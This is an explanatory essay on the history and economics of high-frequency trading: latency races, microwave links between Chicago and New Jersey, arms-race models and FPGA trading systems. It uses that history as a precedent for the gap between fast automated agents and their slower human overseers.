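# High-frequency trading as a precedent for AI agents that act faster than people can follow

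## How trading came to run faster than people can follow

High-frequency trading is automated trading that profits from reacting within milliseconds (thousandths of a second) or less and usually holds what it buys only briefly. It grew on American stock exchanges in the 2000s and made finance one of the first fields in which people let machines make consequential decisions and finish acting on them before anyone could look. The people responsible for those machines still need seconds to notice a problem, minutes to identify it, and sometimes days to decide what to do about it.

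General AI agents, which pursue goals through many kinds of action rather than one narrow task, can now also act faster than people can follow. Markets have had this problem for about twenty years, with several crashes and many attempts at safeguards. How much of that experience applies to AI agents depends on details of how a market works, so those details come first.

### The order book and the market maker

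An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists standing offers to buy and sell, and a computer matches them. Suppose the best offer to buy a stock is $20.00, and sellers offer 200 shares at $20.02 and 500 at $20.03. The two-cent gap between the best buying and selling prices is called the spread. A trader who wants to buy 300 shares at once takes the 200 at $20.02 and 100 at $20.03, which raises the best selling price by a cent. Traders call a market liquid when the spread is narrow and there are offers for plenty of shares close to the best prices, because people can then buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

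Many of the standing offers come from market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. In the example, a market maker buys from one customer at $20.00, sells to another at $20.02 and keeps two cents. But if an announcement makes the share worth $20.10 while the market maker's offer to sell at $20.02 still stands, whoever reaches the exchange first buys at the old price. The market maker then loses eight cents a share, four times what it earns on an ordinary purchase and sale. Economists call the cost of trading with someone better informed "adverse selection". *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) describes a standing offer as a free option that its owner grants to everyone else in the market.

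A market maker can protect itself by widening the spread, which makes its customers pay for the risk, or by cancelling the old offer before anyone takes it. Cancelling in time depends on latency, the delay between an event and a system's response reaching its destination. The trader hoping to catch the old price also needs low latency, so each side gains by being slightly faster than the other, whatever the absolute speed. Hendershott and colleagues pointed out that this could lead to an unproductive arms race that also widens spreads.

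### From seconds to microseconds

When Congress called for a national market system in 1975, exchanges with manual trading floors dominated share trading, according to the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 shares of IBM might hire a floor broker at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The broker would stand where IBM traded and buy a little at a time through the day, using his judgement to avoid pushing up the price. Programs that split large orders into small ones later took over much of this work at lower cost.

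Electronic trading replaced the exchange floors in stages. Trading in Nasdaq's shares had been highly automated since the 1990s. The Brattle Group's *Trading at the speed of Light* (2011) dates the take-off of high-frequency trading to 1998, when the SEC introduced rules for electronic trading venues. The NYSE was the slowest to change. Until the mid-2000s, other venues could not simply ignore a better price quoted by hand on a floor, however slowly the floor responded. The SEC removed that protection for manual quotes in a 2005 rule, and in October 2006 the NYSE began to offer fully automated access to its prices. Trading in NYSE-listed shares then changed quickly, as the SEC's figures show.

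| NYSE-listed shares | 2005 | 2009 (to October) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the NYSE to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all venues | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |
| NYSE's part of the volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |

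By the time of the release, some exchanges were publishing average response times below one millisecond. In the accompanying announcement, the SEC (2010) described the acceleration as "from seconds to milliseconds to microseconds" (millionths of a second). In International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026), the Edinburgh finance professor Gbenga Ibikunle calls trading within nanoseconds, or billionths of a second, the norm. Light travels about a foot in a nanosecond, so no order can travel between cities in that time. The figure can only describe what happens inside a machine, or the margin by which one firm beats another, often from computers in the exchange's own data centre.

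Message traffic better shows what a human observer faced. Hendershott and colleagues counted the electronic orders, cancellations and trade reports for the shares of the largest NYSE companies. Early in 2001 the average stock in this group generated about 35 messages a minute, or one every 1.7 seconds, which a person could still just about read. By the end of 2005 it generated about 250 a minute. Most of the growth was in orders that never led to a trade. A Nasdaq executive recalled that customers had once sent one order for each trade, but that by 2007 they were sending as many as fifty.

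The NYSE's president, Lynn Martin, said in October 2025 that the exchange had handled 1.2 trillion messages on its peak day that April (Fortune, 2025). That is more than 50 million a second if they all arrived during the regular session of six and a half hours. ICE, which owns the exchange, counts two days above a trillion in 2025, and *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reports a third such day. Martin said that the exchange cannot watch such traffic "with a bunch of humans" and uses AI to look for misconduct, so a machine checks the market's record before any person does.

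Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of volume depend on who is counting, because the term has no settled definition, as the SEC has noted. The most useful recent estimate is in *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (O'Connor, 2025), from the broker Liquidnet, which puts non-bank market makers and high-frequency firms together at close to 45% of American share volume in September 2025. The Brattle Group put high-frequency firms at over 70% in 2011, up from less than 10% of trades at the start of the 2000s. The 70% and 45% figures are not good evidence of a decline, because they come from different sources that use different categories. For Europe, *Esma Struggles to Define HFT* (Flanagan, 2014) reports the securities regulator's range of 24% to 43% of value traded, based on data for 100 shares in May 2013, which is wide mostly because definitions differ.

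### Spreads in ordinary times

Investors who weren't competing on speed seem to have gained from faster trading, at least on ordinary days, but this is hard to show. Algorithmic trading and liquidity both rose through the 2000s, but the programs could have caused the improvement, followed it, or merely coincided with it. Their expected effect is also mixed, because programs that supply standing offers should narrow spreads through competition, while those that hunt for out-of-date offers should widen them.

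Hendershott and colleagues used a change at the NYSE to separate cause from coincidence. Until 2003 the exchange's specialists, the market makers assigned to each share, published the best buying and selling prices by hand. Early that year the exchange began replacing the manual quote with an automatic one that updated whenever the order book changed, and it switched different shares on different dates. Algorithms got quicker feedback in the shares that had switched, and message traffic in those shares rose. Because the switching dates didn't depend on the prior state of each share's market, the economists could compare shares that had switched with shares that had not.

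Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found that spreads narrowed and adverse selection fell sharply for large companies after the switch. They found no significant effect for smaller companies, but note that the test was weaker there and may have lacked the statistical power to detect one. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* (2011) keeps the main conclusion.

The economists were surprised that market makers' takings rose. They had expected competition among market makers to lower what customers paid, which would have cut those takings. But market makers can earn more even as customers pay less. In an invented example, a market maker loses 1.5 cents of a two-cent spread to better-informed traders and keeps 0.5. If faster updating cuts the loss to 0.8 cents and the spread falls to 1.6, the customer saves 0.4 cents and the market maker keeps 0.8. The economists tentatively suggest that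 takings rose because good algorithms took time and money to build, so the best ones had few rivals for a while.

This evidence is good but narrow. The change came in 2003, when the NYSE still needed seconds to execute an order, and the study counts a pension fund's order-splitting program as "algorithmic trading" along with the fast market maker. The study cannot show whether investors gained anything more from going from one millisecond to one microsecond. Later research on high-frequency trading itself seems to point the same way, though less firmly. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* describes a transatlantic group that asked whether markets need such trading and concluded, with caveats, that they largely do. Ibikunle is more worried. He describes flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover very quickly, as a regular occurrence,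 and his article cites studies in which high-frequency trading affects companies' financing costs and investment decisions, though not uniformly.

Fast market makers still charge more when markets are volatile. O'Connor reports that the average spread through August 2025 was 50% wider than in the same months of 2024, after a spring of tariff announcements and high volatility, and that these conditions suited high-frequency firms. This is consistent with the 2003 result, which compared shares with more and less algorithmic trading in the same period rather than calm years with volatile ones. An average improvement in spreads is therefore weak evidence of how the same machines trade when markets are under stress.

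### The speed gap

Stress matters because of the speed gap, the difference between the time a system needs to act and the time its overseers need to notice, understand and respond. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg describes a closely related idea in his 2018 article *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. He calls a gap in speed between computation and control a "cybernetic gap", and uses control theory, the study of how one system keeps another on course, to explain why it is dangerous.

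A controller, such as a thermostat or a helmsman, watches a quantity and acts to keep it where it should be. Every controller works from slightly old information. A helmsman's correction works if the boat has barely moved since he last looked, but if the boat has already swung round, the correction pushes it further the wrong way and it begins to sway from side to side. When the quantity changes faster than the controller can track, the controller loses control of it, possibly with catastrophic results, and Sandberg observes that such a system can suddenly become worse than useless.

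A textbook equation makes the threshold exact. Let *x* be the distance off course, and let the controller push back in proportion to the error it saw τ seconds ago:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

Here *k* measures how strongly the system responds to a correction. The error dies away only if *k* times τ is less than π/2, about 1.57. With a delay of one second and *k* equal to 1 per second, the product is 1, and the system settles after some swings. If the system responds twice as fast and the controller is unchanged, the product is 2, and each swing is larger than the last.

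The same arithmetic explains why speed can also make a system safer. Halving the delay in the unstable case brings the product back down to 1. Sandberg calls this change a "cybernetic feedback shift", in which a system that used to lurch becomes steady once its controller is fast enough. An airbag is useful because its electronics can determine whether to inflate it within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, which is faster than any driver could react. If the controller and the system it controls speed up equally, the system's stability doesn't change.

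Both halves of this apply to trading. The market maker's software is a controller that keeps its offers close to what the share is worth. Adverse selection fell after 2003, as one would expect when that controller gets faster. But the firm's risk managers, the exchange and ultimately the regulator also have to control the software, and they did not speed up nearly as much. Sandberg notes that human institutions generally work in layers, with slow laws governing faster policies, which govern even faster daily conduct, and that control over the whole lapses when one layer becomes disconnected from the next.

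Losing track of a single fast program is only one way that can happen. The parts of a system may each work properly while the whole goes wrong, or they may fail to coordinate in time. Speed also leaves less time for checking. In October 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a tweet about the Yom Kippur war of forty years earlier. A program that stopped to verify the news would have traded too late, and Sandberg says that once prices were moving, acting on the truth alone was no longer profitable. Automatic overseers can close some of the gap, but someone has to decide beforehand what they should look for. Sandberg sees this weakness in the circuit breakers that halt trading.

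### Four milliseconds as 67 minutes

Sandberg measures how slow the outside world is for a fast controller by counting the processor cycles that pass while a signal travels to the thing being controlled and back. The count is the round-trip distance divided by the signal's speed, multiplied by the processor's cycles per second. A processor running at three billion cycles a second completes 12 million cycles in four milliseconds, about the time light takes to travel 1,200 kilometres, slightly more than the distance from Chicago to New York.

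People find it easier to picture the same sum in terms of a mind. Imagine one that works as ours does but a million times faster. The delay it would feel is the physical delay times the speed-up:

0.004 seconds × 1,000,000 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

A question sent over that distance would bring its answer after more than two hours, with plenty of time to think about something else.

The figure compares only numbers of steps. Trading programs do not experience waiting, impatience or anything like an hour of reflection, and a program may spend very few of its available steps on any one decision. A more useful figure for the people in charge is the number of actions a program can take before they understand that it has gone wrong. If it acts once every millisecond and they need ten minutes, it has time for 600,000 more actions.

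## The race for speed between Chicago and New York

Between 2010 and 2012, trading firms and their suppliers committed roughly half a billion dollars to cutting about three milliseconds from the time a message takes to travel from Chicago to the New York area. They chose this route because the shares of large American companies trade in the New York area, while the price that usually moves first is set in Chicago.

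The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) trades the E-mini, a futures contract (an agreement to buy or sell later at a price fixed now) that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies. The stock exchanges' computers are in northern New Jersey, where traders buy and sell SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices can't move far apart, because anyone could then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. When the E-mini rises, offers to sell SPY at the old price are briefly out of date. Economists use the term latency arbitrage for accepting such offers before their owners can change them.

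Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, measured how closely trading in New Jersey follows trading in Chicago. They used exchange records for 558 trading days from April 2010 to August 2012 to measure SPY activity in the 30 milliseconds before and after each millisecond in which the E-mini's price changed. On one ordinary day in February 2012, traders typically responded to a rise in the E-mini by withdrawing about 400 SPY shares from sale and offering to buy about 400 more, within the seventh millisecond. Over the whole period, SPY traded about thirty times faster than usual when the E-mini moved, and these bursts made up 15% of all SPY trades.

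### Glass, then air

In spring 2010, markets in New Jersey could respond to a price change in Chicago after 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds over the fastest fibre-optic route. That August a Mississippi start-up called Spread Networks opened a shorter cable, which press reports estimated had cost $300 million. WatersTechnology's *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link* gives the promised round trip as 13.33 milliseconds, or a little over 6.65 each way. This was close to the practical limit for fibre. Brennan Carley, an executive at the company, explained that light would need about 12.5 milliseconds for the round trip in a fibre with no slack, and that 13 was the fastest anyone could realistically achieve.

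Signals in the cable's glass fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2014) explains in *Be grateful for drizzle*. Microwaves travel through air at almost full speed, and a chain of towers can follow a straighter line than a cable because it can cross lakes and other places where cable is hard to lay. AT&T had already opened a microwave relay between New York and Chicago in 1949 to carry telephone calls and television. Laughlin and colleagues estimate that the first of the new microwave networks for trading had all its licences by autumn 2010, within months of the cable's opening, and may have been carrying prices early the next year.

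| Link between Chicago and New Jersey | One-way time | Time above the limit set by light |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest fibre before August 2010 | 7.25–7.95 ms | 3.32–4.02 ms |
| Spread Networks cable, 2010 | 6.65 ms | 2.72 ms |
| Microwave networks licensed by September 2012 | 4.2–5.2 ms | 0.27–1.27 ms |
| Best microwave route that Laughlin and colleagues expected | 4.03 ms | 0.10 ms |
| Light in a vacuum | 3.93 ms | none |

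Firms kept quiet about their towers, but anyone who transmits on these frequencies in the United States has to file the details with the Federal Communications Commission, whose records are public. From those records Laughlin and colleagues reconstructed fifteen complete routes. They split each route's delay beyond the light limit into two parts:

extra delay = (number of hops × delay per radio) + (extra distance ÷ speed of light)

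With towers of ordinary height, the Earth's curvature limits each hop to about 70 kilometres, so even a good route needs around twenty hops. A network licensed to a company called Jefferson Microwave had 20 hops and was only 9 kilometres longer than the shortest possible path. If each radio adds 10 microseconds, its extra delay was 230 microseconds, with 200 from the radios and 30 from the added distance. Thought Transmissions' network had 81 hops and was 122 kilometres longer than the shortest path, for a total extra delay of about 1,216 microseconds. Skill in choosing towers mattered more than spending, since at $250,000 a hop the slower network would have cost about $20 million to build and the faster one about $5 million.

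Traders gave up reliability and capacity for the speed. Rain can interrupt a microwave link, and all fifteen networks together could carry only about 3.4 gigabits a second, a tiny fraction of what fibre carries. But a trader who wants to know whether the E-mini has gone up or down needs very little data. Laughlin and colleagues calculated that the price changes driving SPY amounted to about one bit a second, close to the capacity of Edison's stock ticker.

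They estimate that the fifteen networks cost about $139 million or more to build and about another $100 million to run for five years. With Spread's cable, the total passes $500 million. Much of this bought an advantage that lasted a year or two, because a link slightly slower than the best one is worth little to a trader who has to arrive first. Writing in the London Review of Books (2019), MacKenzie counted at least 17 microwave links built on the route since 2010, of which only three firms' links were still competitive.

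From late 2011, the records also show SPY responding less than 3.93 milliseconds after the E-mini moved, sooner than light could have carried the news. Laughlin and colleagues offer two explanations. Programs in New Jersey may have predicted the E-mini's next move from earlier data, or firms trading in both places may have used GPS clocks to time their orders in advance, so that the orders arrived together without any message between the two places. Once the delay was close to its physical minimum, firms could act sooner only by deciding before the news arrived.

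### A place beside the exchange

A fast link between cities is of little use if the trader's computer is across town from the exchange, so firms rent space for their machines in the exchange's data centre, an arrangement called co-location.

In 2010 CME moved the computer that matches its orders from central Chicago to Aurora, about 60 kilometres to the west, but it kept providing co-location at the old building until January 2012. A firm with a machine there and a microwave link starting in Aurora had to bring its prices into the city and send them back out, which could add up to half a millisecond. Laughlin and colleagues found a drop in response times in late January 2012, when co-location moved to Aurora too. This gain required no new towers and was potentially as large as the difference between a mediocre microwave network and a good one.

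Distances inside the building matter too. A signal in fibre travels about 20 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a firm whose machine was 50 metres further from the matching computer than its rival's would be 250 nanoseconds behind in each direction. Exchanges commonly prevent this by giving every tenant a cable of the same length and coiling the slack for those who sit closer. This doesn't help traders outside the building, and tenants can still compete on everything else, including the hardware in their machines.

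### Quoting or racing

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) gave the best-known argument that the race won't end, even once firms have equal cables and are about as fast as the speed of light allows. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* traces the race to the way exchanges handle orders, one at a time and in the order they arrive.

Their model has one share and one public signal, from which everyone can see what the share is worth. The E-mini's price plays roughly this role for SPY. Investors arrive at random moments wanting to buy or sell, for reasons unrelated to the signal. There are also *N* trading firms, all equally fast. One of them acts as market maker while the others wait. It offers to sell at a price above the share's value and to buy at a price equally far below it.

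If the signal then jumps by more than half the spread, one of the market maker's offers is out of date, and all *N* firms see this at the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, and the other *N* − 1 firms send orders to trade at the old price. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. Because the firms are equally fast, the market maker cancels in time in only one of every *N* such jumps on average, even though it knows as much as its rivals.

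Any firm can choose to quote or to race, so in equilibrium the two must pay the same. Take the simple case where every jump is the same size, *g*. Let *h* be half the spread, *a* the number of shares that investors trade per minute, and *b* the number of shares per minute that the market maker has on offer when the signal jumps against it. Then:

income from quoting = a·h − b·(g − h)·(N − 1)/N

income from racing = b·(g − h)·1/N

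Setting these equal and moving the losses to one side gives

a·h = b·(g − h)

For any number of firms *N*, the amount investors pay through the spread equals the total amount the firms race for. When jumps vary in size, *g* − *h* is replaced by the average amount by which a jump exceeds half the spread, with smaller jumps counted as zero.

For example, suppose investors trade 1,000 shares a minute, and the signal jumps by six cents twice a minute while the market maker has 100 shares on offer, so *b* is 200. The condition becomes 1,000*h* = 200(6 − *h*), which gives *h* = 1 cent and a spread of two cents. Investors pay $10 a minute, and the out-of-date offers are also worth $10 a minute. With five firms, the market maker takes in $10 from investors and loses four-fifths of the $10 in out-of-date offers, which leaves it with $2. Each of the other four firms wins a fifth of the value of those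 offers, which is also $2.

No other spread would last. At three cents the market maker would keep $7.80 a minute while a racer made $1.80, so a racer would start quoting and undercut the market maker. At one cent the market maker would lose $3.80 a minute and stop quoting.

Suppose every firm pays for a microwave link and gets its prices two milliseconds sooner. Each still wins one race in five. The investors still pay $10 a minute, because the condition depends on how often and how far the signal jumps, not on latency. But if one firm keeps its old cable while the other four upgrade, it wins no races. If it quotes instead, it loses the full $10 every minute and has nothing left. So every firm upgrades, and they all end up where they started, minus the cost of the links. Budish and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does what is best for itself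 and all end up worse off.

Cheaper technology doesn't help either. If being fast costs each firm $2 a minute, five firms can cover their costs, and together they spend $10. If the cost falls to $1, more firms join until there are ten, and total spending on speed is still $10. In the model, all of this money comes from investors, who would get a narrower spread if market makers could reliably withdraw their old offers in time. Budish, Cramton and Shim concluded that exchanges should collect orders over short intervals and execute them together in batch auctions.

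The model is deliberately simple. Real firms differ in speed, and a market maker that was consistently faster than the rest would escape more often than once in *N*. The economists' claim about the size of the prize doesn't depend much on firms being equally fast, and they could check it against prices.

### Shorter opportunities, similar profits

Budish and colleagues compared the E-mini with SPY from 2005 to 2011, using records precise to the millisecond. The two prices move together almost perfectly over an hour, but their movements are almost unrelated over a millisecond, because a change in one place has not yet had time to show up in the other. Anyone fast enough can profit from each gap by buying the cheaper instrument and selling the more expensive one.

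The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Over the same years, the median profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points, or about $4 a contract, since a point on the E-mini is worth $50. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility, with no steady decline, and was highest during the financial crisis of 2008. Traders had to be about fourteen times faster to earn the same amount per opportunity, whereas that amount should have shrunk if competition were using up the opportunities.

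The economists left out opportunities too short for light to make the trip, so the 7-millisecond figure could not have fallen below that travel time. That makes the fall in duration slightly less informative towards the end, but it doesn't affect the finding on profits much. Laughlin and colleagues, using a different method and later data, also found that the speed traders needed increased. To capture 95% of the profit available from SPY's responses to the E-mini, a trader needed a one-way time of 8 milliseconds at the start of their period and 5 by the end.

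Laughlin and colleagues estimated the profit from SPY's responses at about half a billion dollars over 28 months, or a little over $200 million a year. Budish and colleagues estimated about $75 million a year from trading the E-mini against SPY. Laughlin and colleagues counted a full price step of profit on every extra share, while Budish and colleagues subtracted the cost of crossing the spread, which probably explains much of the gap. Either amount would justify a $5 million microwave network, and both cover only one of many pairs of securities.

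### Counting the losers

Both groups inferred the race from prices. They couldn't observe it directly because ordinary exchange data record only successful actions. Suppose someone buys shares offered at $20.02, and the offer disappears. The buyer may be a pension fund that wanted the shares, or one of six firms that beat the other five to an out-of-date price. The order book looks the same in either case. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing the winner of a race but none of the losers.

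Firms that lose a race still leave a record in the messages they send to the exchange. A trader who arrives too late has sent an order to buy an offer that is already gone, and a market maker who arrives too late has asked to cancel an offer that someone has already taken. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained these failed messages from the London Stock Exchange for about nine weeks of 2015. The messages let them look for moments when several firms went after the same offer at nearly the same time and at least one failed.

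For shares in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, they found about one race a minute in each share, or around 500 in a trading day. The races accounted for about 20% of trading volume. They most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, measured from the first message that succeeded to the first that failed. Light in a fibre travels only one or two kilometres in that time, so a slightly longer cable could decide the result. This figure is the winning margin, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7 milliseconds found for 2011, which is how long an opportunity stayed open.

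The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). But races were so common that Aquilina and colleagues estimate their combined effect was like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on all trading, or $5 on a trade of $100,000. They calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the market's cost of liquidity by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

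The study also found that just six firms accounted for more than 80% of all race wins and losses. This concentration fits the cost of staying among the fastest and what happened to the microwave links, but it differs greatly from the model, in which anyone who pays for speed can join.

### How much of the five billion is waste

Society as a whole probably loses less than $5 billion a year to the race. The $5 billion is the prize, which passes from investors, through the spread, to the firms that win. The waste is what firms spend on towers, cables, chips and engineers to win it. In the model the two sums are equal, because new firms keep entering until they spend the whole prize on speed. Six firms do most of the racing, though, so they probably keep some of the prize as profit. Investors lose the same amount whether firms spend the prize or keep it.

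The worldwide figure is also an extrapolation. At half a basis point, $5 billion corresponds to about $100 trillion of trading, but only trading on one exchange over nine weeks was measured. Other exchanges have different tick sizes, fees and mixes of traders. The estimate seems good enough to show that the cost is in the billions rather than the millions, though it could easily be off by a factor of two.

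Defenders of high-frequency trading argue more broadly that it makes markets more efficient and more liquid, a view Romero (2015) summarises in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) observes that fast reactions to news help prices absorb information sooner. This is true, but the benefit must be weighed against the cost of saving the last few milliseconds. The E-mini's price reached New Jersey over ordinary fibre in under 8 milliseconds before anyone built a tower. It's hard to think of a company or a pension fund that would make a better decision because SPY reflected the news 3 milliseconds earlier.

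The narrower spreads that followed the NYSE's switch to automatic quotes are stronger support for the defenders' case, because the fast market makers who helped narrow them needed some of the same equipment that racers use. The 17% is a saving relative to today's costs under a better-designed market. It doesn't mean investors would be better off going back to slow trading, and a new design might have costs of its own.

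But narrow spreads can also be misleading. *High‐Frequency Trading and Market Performance* examines a different use of speed, in which a fast firm notices the first part of an investor's large purchase and gets to the remaining offers before the investor does. The firm may cancel its own offers or buy up other people's. In the paper's model, faster firms do this more successfully and spreads narrow, but investors produce less information. An investor who spends months studying a company earns less if fast traders take part of the gain as soon as she starts to buy, so fewer people will do this research. This loss would not appear in a count of latency-arbitrage races and would be in addition to the $5 billion.

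On balance, the race looks like a moderate cost in a market that became cheaper to use overall. The most secure part of the argument is that firms had good reason to keep buying speed long after the extra speed had stopped being useful to anyone else.

### The best place to stand

The Chicago firms put their computers at the exchanges and paid for links between them. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010) suggested in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage* that a trader might do better somewhere between the exchanges. They considered two distant exchanges that trade closely related securities, such as shares of the same company listed in two countries. When the prices drift apart, a trader can buy the cheaper security and sell the more expensive one, then wait for the prices to converge. Light takes 67 milliseconds to travel between opposite points on the Earth's surface, so the gap may have shrunk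 by the time an order arrives.

Put a computer somewhere on the line between exchanges X and Y. It receives prices from both, compares them and sends an order to each. Every price is already slightly old, and ages again by the same amount while the order travels back. Let *T* be the time light needs between the exchanges, and let *a*ₓ and *a*ᵧ be the speeds at which unusual prices at X and Y return to normal. For rapid price swings of similar size and opposite direction, the best distance from X, measured in light-travel time, is

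d = T · aᵧ / (aₓ + aᵧ)

If mispricings disappear equally fast at both exchanges, the computer belongs at the midpoint. If they disappear twice as fast at X as at Y and the exchanges are 30 milliseconds apart, it belongs 10 milliseconds from X and 20 from Y, because delay matters more where mispricings disappear sooner. Wissner-Gross and Freer mapped these points for every pair of 52 major exchanges, using each exchange's turnover as a stand-in for the speed of correction, and found that many of the points fall in the ocean.

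They acknowledge that two computers, one at each exchange, could carry out any plan that a computer in the middle could, provided the plan was set beforehand. The case for putting a computer in the middle therefore depends on the collateral that exchanges require. A trader with a computer at each end may briefly hold a large purchase at one exchange and a large sale at the other. The two cancel out, but neither exchange can confirm this until a signal has crossed between them, so each may demand enough capital to cover its own side alone. A computer in the middle could satisfy both exchanges by sending each a certified message that the opposite order had just gone out. The trader could also satisfy them by publishing the whole strategy in advance, but would then be unable to adapt it to local events.

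Wissner-Gross and Freer then considered what would happen if enough computers gathered along the route to trade with one another, forming a chain of small markets. In their equations, slow price movements pass along the chain at well below the speed of light, while rapid ones fade out before they reach the next market because local traders have already acted on the price difference and removed it. This is a mathematical result for an idealised chain with no random noise, and nobody has built one.

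In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) applies similar reasoning to minds. He imagines a future economy run by "ems", software copies of individual human brains that can run at different speeds. For two ems to talk comfortably in virtual reality, signals between them have to arrive within their reaction time. Hanson calculates that ems running at a thousand times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other. If a person reacts in about a tenth of a second, such an em reacts in a tenth of a millisecond, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. At a million times human speed, the distance shrinks to 15 metres.

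Hanson therefore expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities. Faster ems and those doing closely connected work would live near the centre, though the very fastest would often live at the edges. He also expects speeds to cluster, with each group running about eight times faster than the next slower one, and cities to divide into districts by speed.

His forecast depends on emulated brains arriving while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability, and so far other kinds of AI have come much further than emulation. But the arithmetic about distance applies to any fast minds that have to wait for each other's replies, emulated or not. Two ems who work together both gain by moving closer to each other, whereas a trading firm that moves closer to the exchange gains only until its rivals do the same.

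## How a microsecond trading system decides in advance

At Eurex, Deutsche Börse's futures exchange, around ten trading firms can respond to a change in the busiest contracts in less than 2,830 nanoseconds. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) measures this from when an update passes one point in the exchange's network to when the reply passes another, and attributes 2,787 nanoseconds to the exchange's own equipment. That leaves less than 43 nanoseconds for the firms' machines, or about 130 cycles of a processor running at three billion cycles a second.

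A microsecond is far too short for a person to take part in a trading decision, and too short for a computer to weigh much evidence. Firms therefore use pre-committed strategies, which are rules that people set before an event and a machine executes without further deliberation.

### One message through the machine

*Material Signals* (MacKenzie, 2018) describes these systems, drawing on interviews with 194 people in the markets, 54 of them high-frequency traders. An exchange sends out a short message for each new order, cancellation or trade, because sending its whole order book after every change would be too slow. Each firm's computers use these messages to maintain a copy of the book. Firms that trade shares combine the copies from several exchanges into one.

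At Eurex, a message arrives at ten bits per nanosecond. The first bits show only that something has happened. An address then identifies the data stream, and a length field indicates the type of message, such as a trade or a single new order. The quantity and price can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the first bit.

A firm that waited for the price could lose the race, so the fastest firms start to reply as soon as the first bit arrives and keep reading while they send their own message. An early start secures a place in the queue at the exchange's switches. If the rest of the incoming message is uninteresting, the machine changes the address on its half-sent reply to a dummy address, and the exchange's first switch discards the reply. Eurex introduced the dummy address in July 2020 because firms had been loading its trading system with pointless transactions to hold their places. In Global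 Trading's *The need for speed*, Vincent Akkermans, a former developer at the trading firm Optiver, describes a similar technique, in which a firm starts an order and then cancels it by leaving it incomplete.

According to the consultancy Celent, Mosaic Finance claims that the fastest reactions in Deutsche Börse's data fell from 20 nanoseconds to 2 in three years. Only 20 bits arrive in 2 nanoseconds, too few to include a price. Mosaic is an interested party that has complained about such practices, but its figure is consistent with the exchange's own description of replies that begin with the first bit.

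Once the machine has enough of the message, it compares the contents with stored triggers. If one matches, the machine completes an order it has already largely prepared. The order must also pass automatic checks, such as limits on size and price, which American law requires brokers to apply. The firm must either run these checks within the same few nanoseconds or apply them to the prepared orders beforehand. The exchange has its own limits to protect itself from malfunctioning programs, such as a maximum of 250 transactions a second on its fastest type of connection.

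Even when a firm decides quickly, the exchange may take longer to act on the decision. Eurex's matching computer can start to process roughly 300 messages per millisecond, but in a burst of activity they can arrive much faster than that. A cancellation behind 3,000 other messages would wait about 10 milliseconds, and in that time someone can still accept the offer the firm is trying to withdraw.

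### Why programmable chips took over

A trader told MacKenzie in 2011 that responding within five microseconds was good enough. By 2016 the same trader needed to respond to simple signals in under one microsecond. General-purpose processors can't easily respond this fast because they carry out instructions in sequence, and in an ordinary computer the operating system must first pass each incoming message from the network card to the trading program. A single fetch from main memory can also take longer than 43 nanoseconds.

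Firms therefore moved the fastest steps to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits firms can configure for a particular task. The bits of a message flow through circuits built for that message format, and several circuits can work on different parts of it at once. No other program shares the chip, so the delay varies little. One supplier quoted by Global Trading says that moving a calculation to an FPGA can cut its time from microseconds to tens of nanoseconds. This is a sales claim, but Eurex's figures show that firms reach such speeds.

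MacKenzie wrote in Berfrois in 2021 that FPGAs are far less flexible than standard computer systems, and that people who can program them well are scarce and expensive. Firms therefore have good reason to keep what runs on the chip simple and do everything else elsewhere.

### Who does the thinking

MacKenzie's interviewees described four types of signal that fast share-trading programs commonly use. The first is a move in a share-index future such as the E-mini. The second is an excess of offers to buy over offers to sell, which suggests that the price is about to rise. The third is a change in a share's order book at one exchange, which is informative about its price at the others. The fourth is a move in one company's shares, which may predict a move in a similar company's, as with Citibank and Bank of America. One market maker called these signals "about 99% of everything". Some firms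 also use machine-readable news, but news is very rare on a scale of microseconds.

Programs usually combine the signals in something close to a linear regression, a weighted sum that predicts the price a moment ahead:

predicted change = w₁ × (move in the future) + w₂ × (excess of buy offers) + w₃ × (moves at other exchanges) + w₄ × (moves in related shares)

Suppose the future has risen by the equivalent of 3 cents a share. The program gives this signal a weight of 0.8, so it contributes 2.4 cents to the predicted rise. Offers to buy also exceed offers to sell by 2,000 shares, which the firm estimates from its records adds another 0.4 cents. If the other signals are zero, the predicted rise is 2.8 cents. The program buys if its threshold is 2 cents but does nothing if its threshold is 3 cents.

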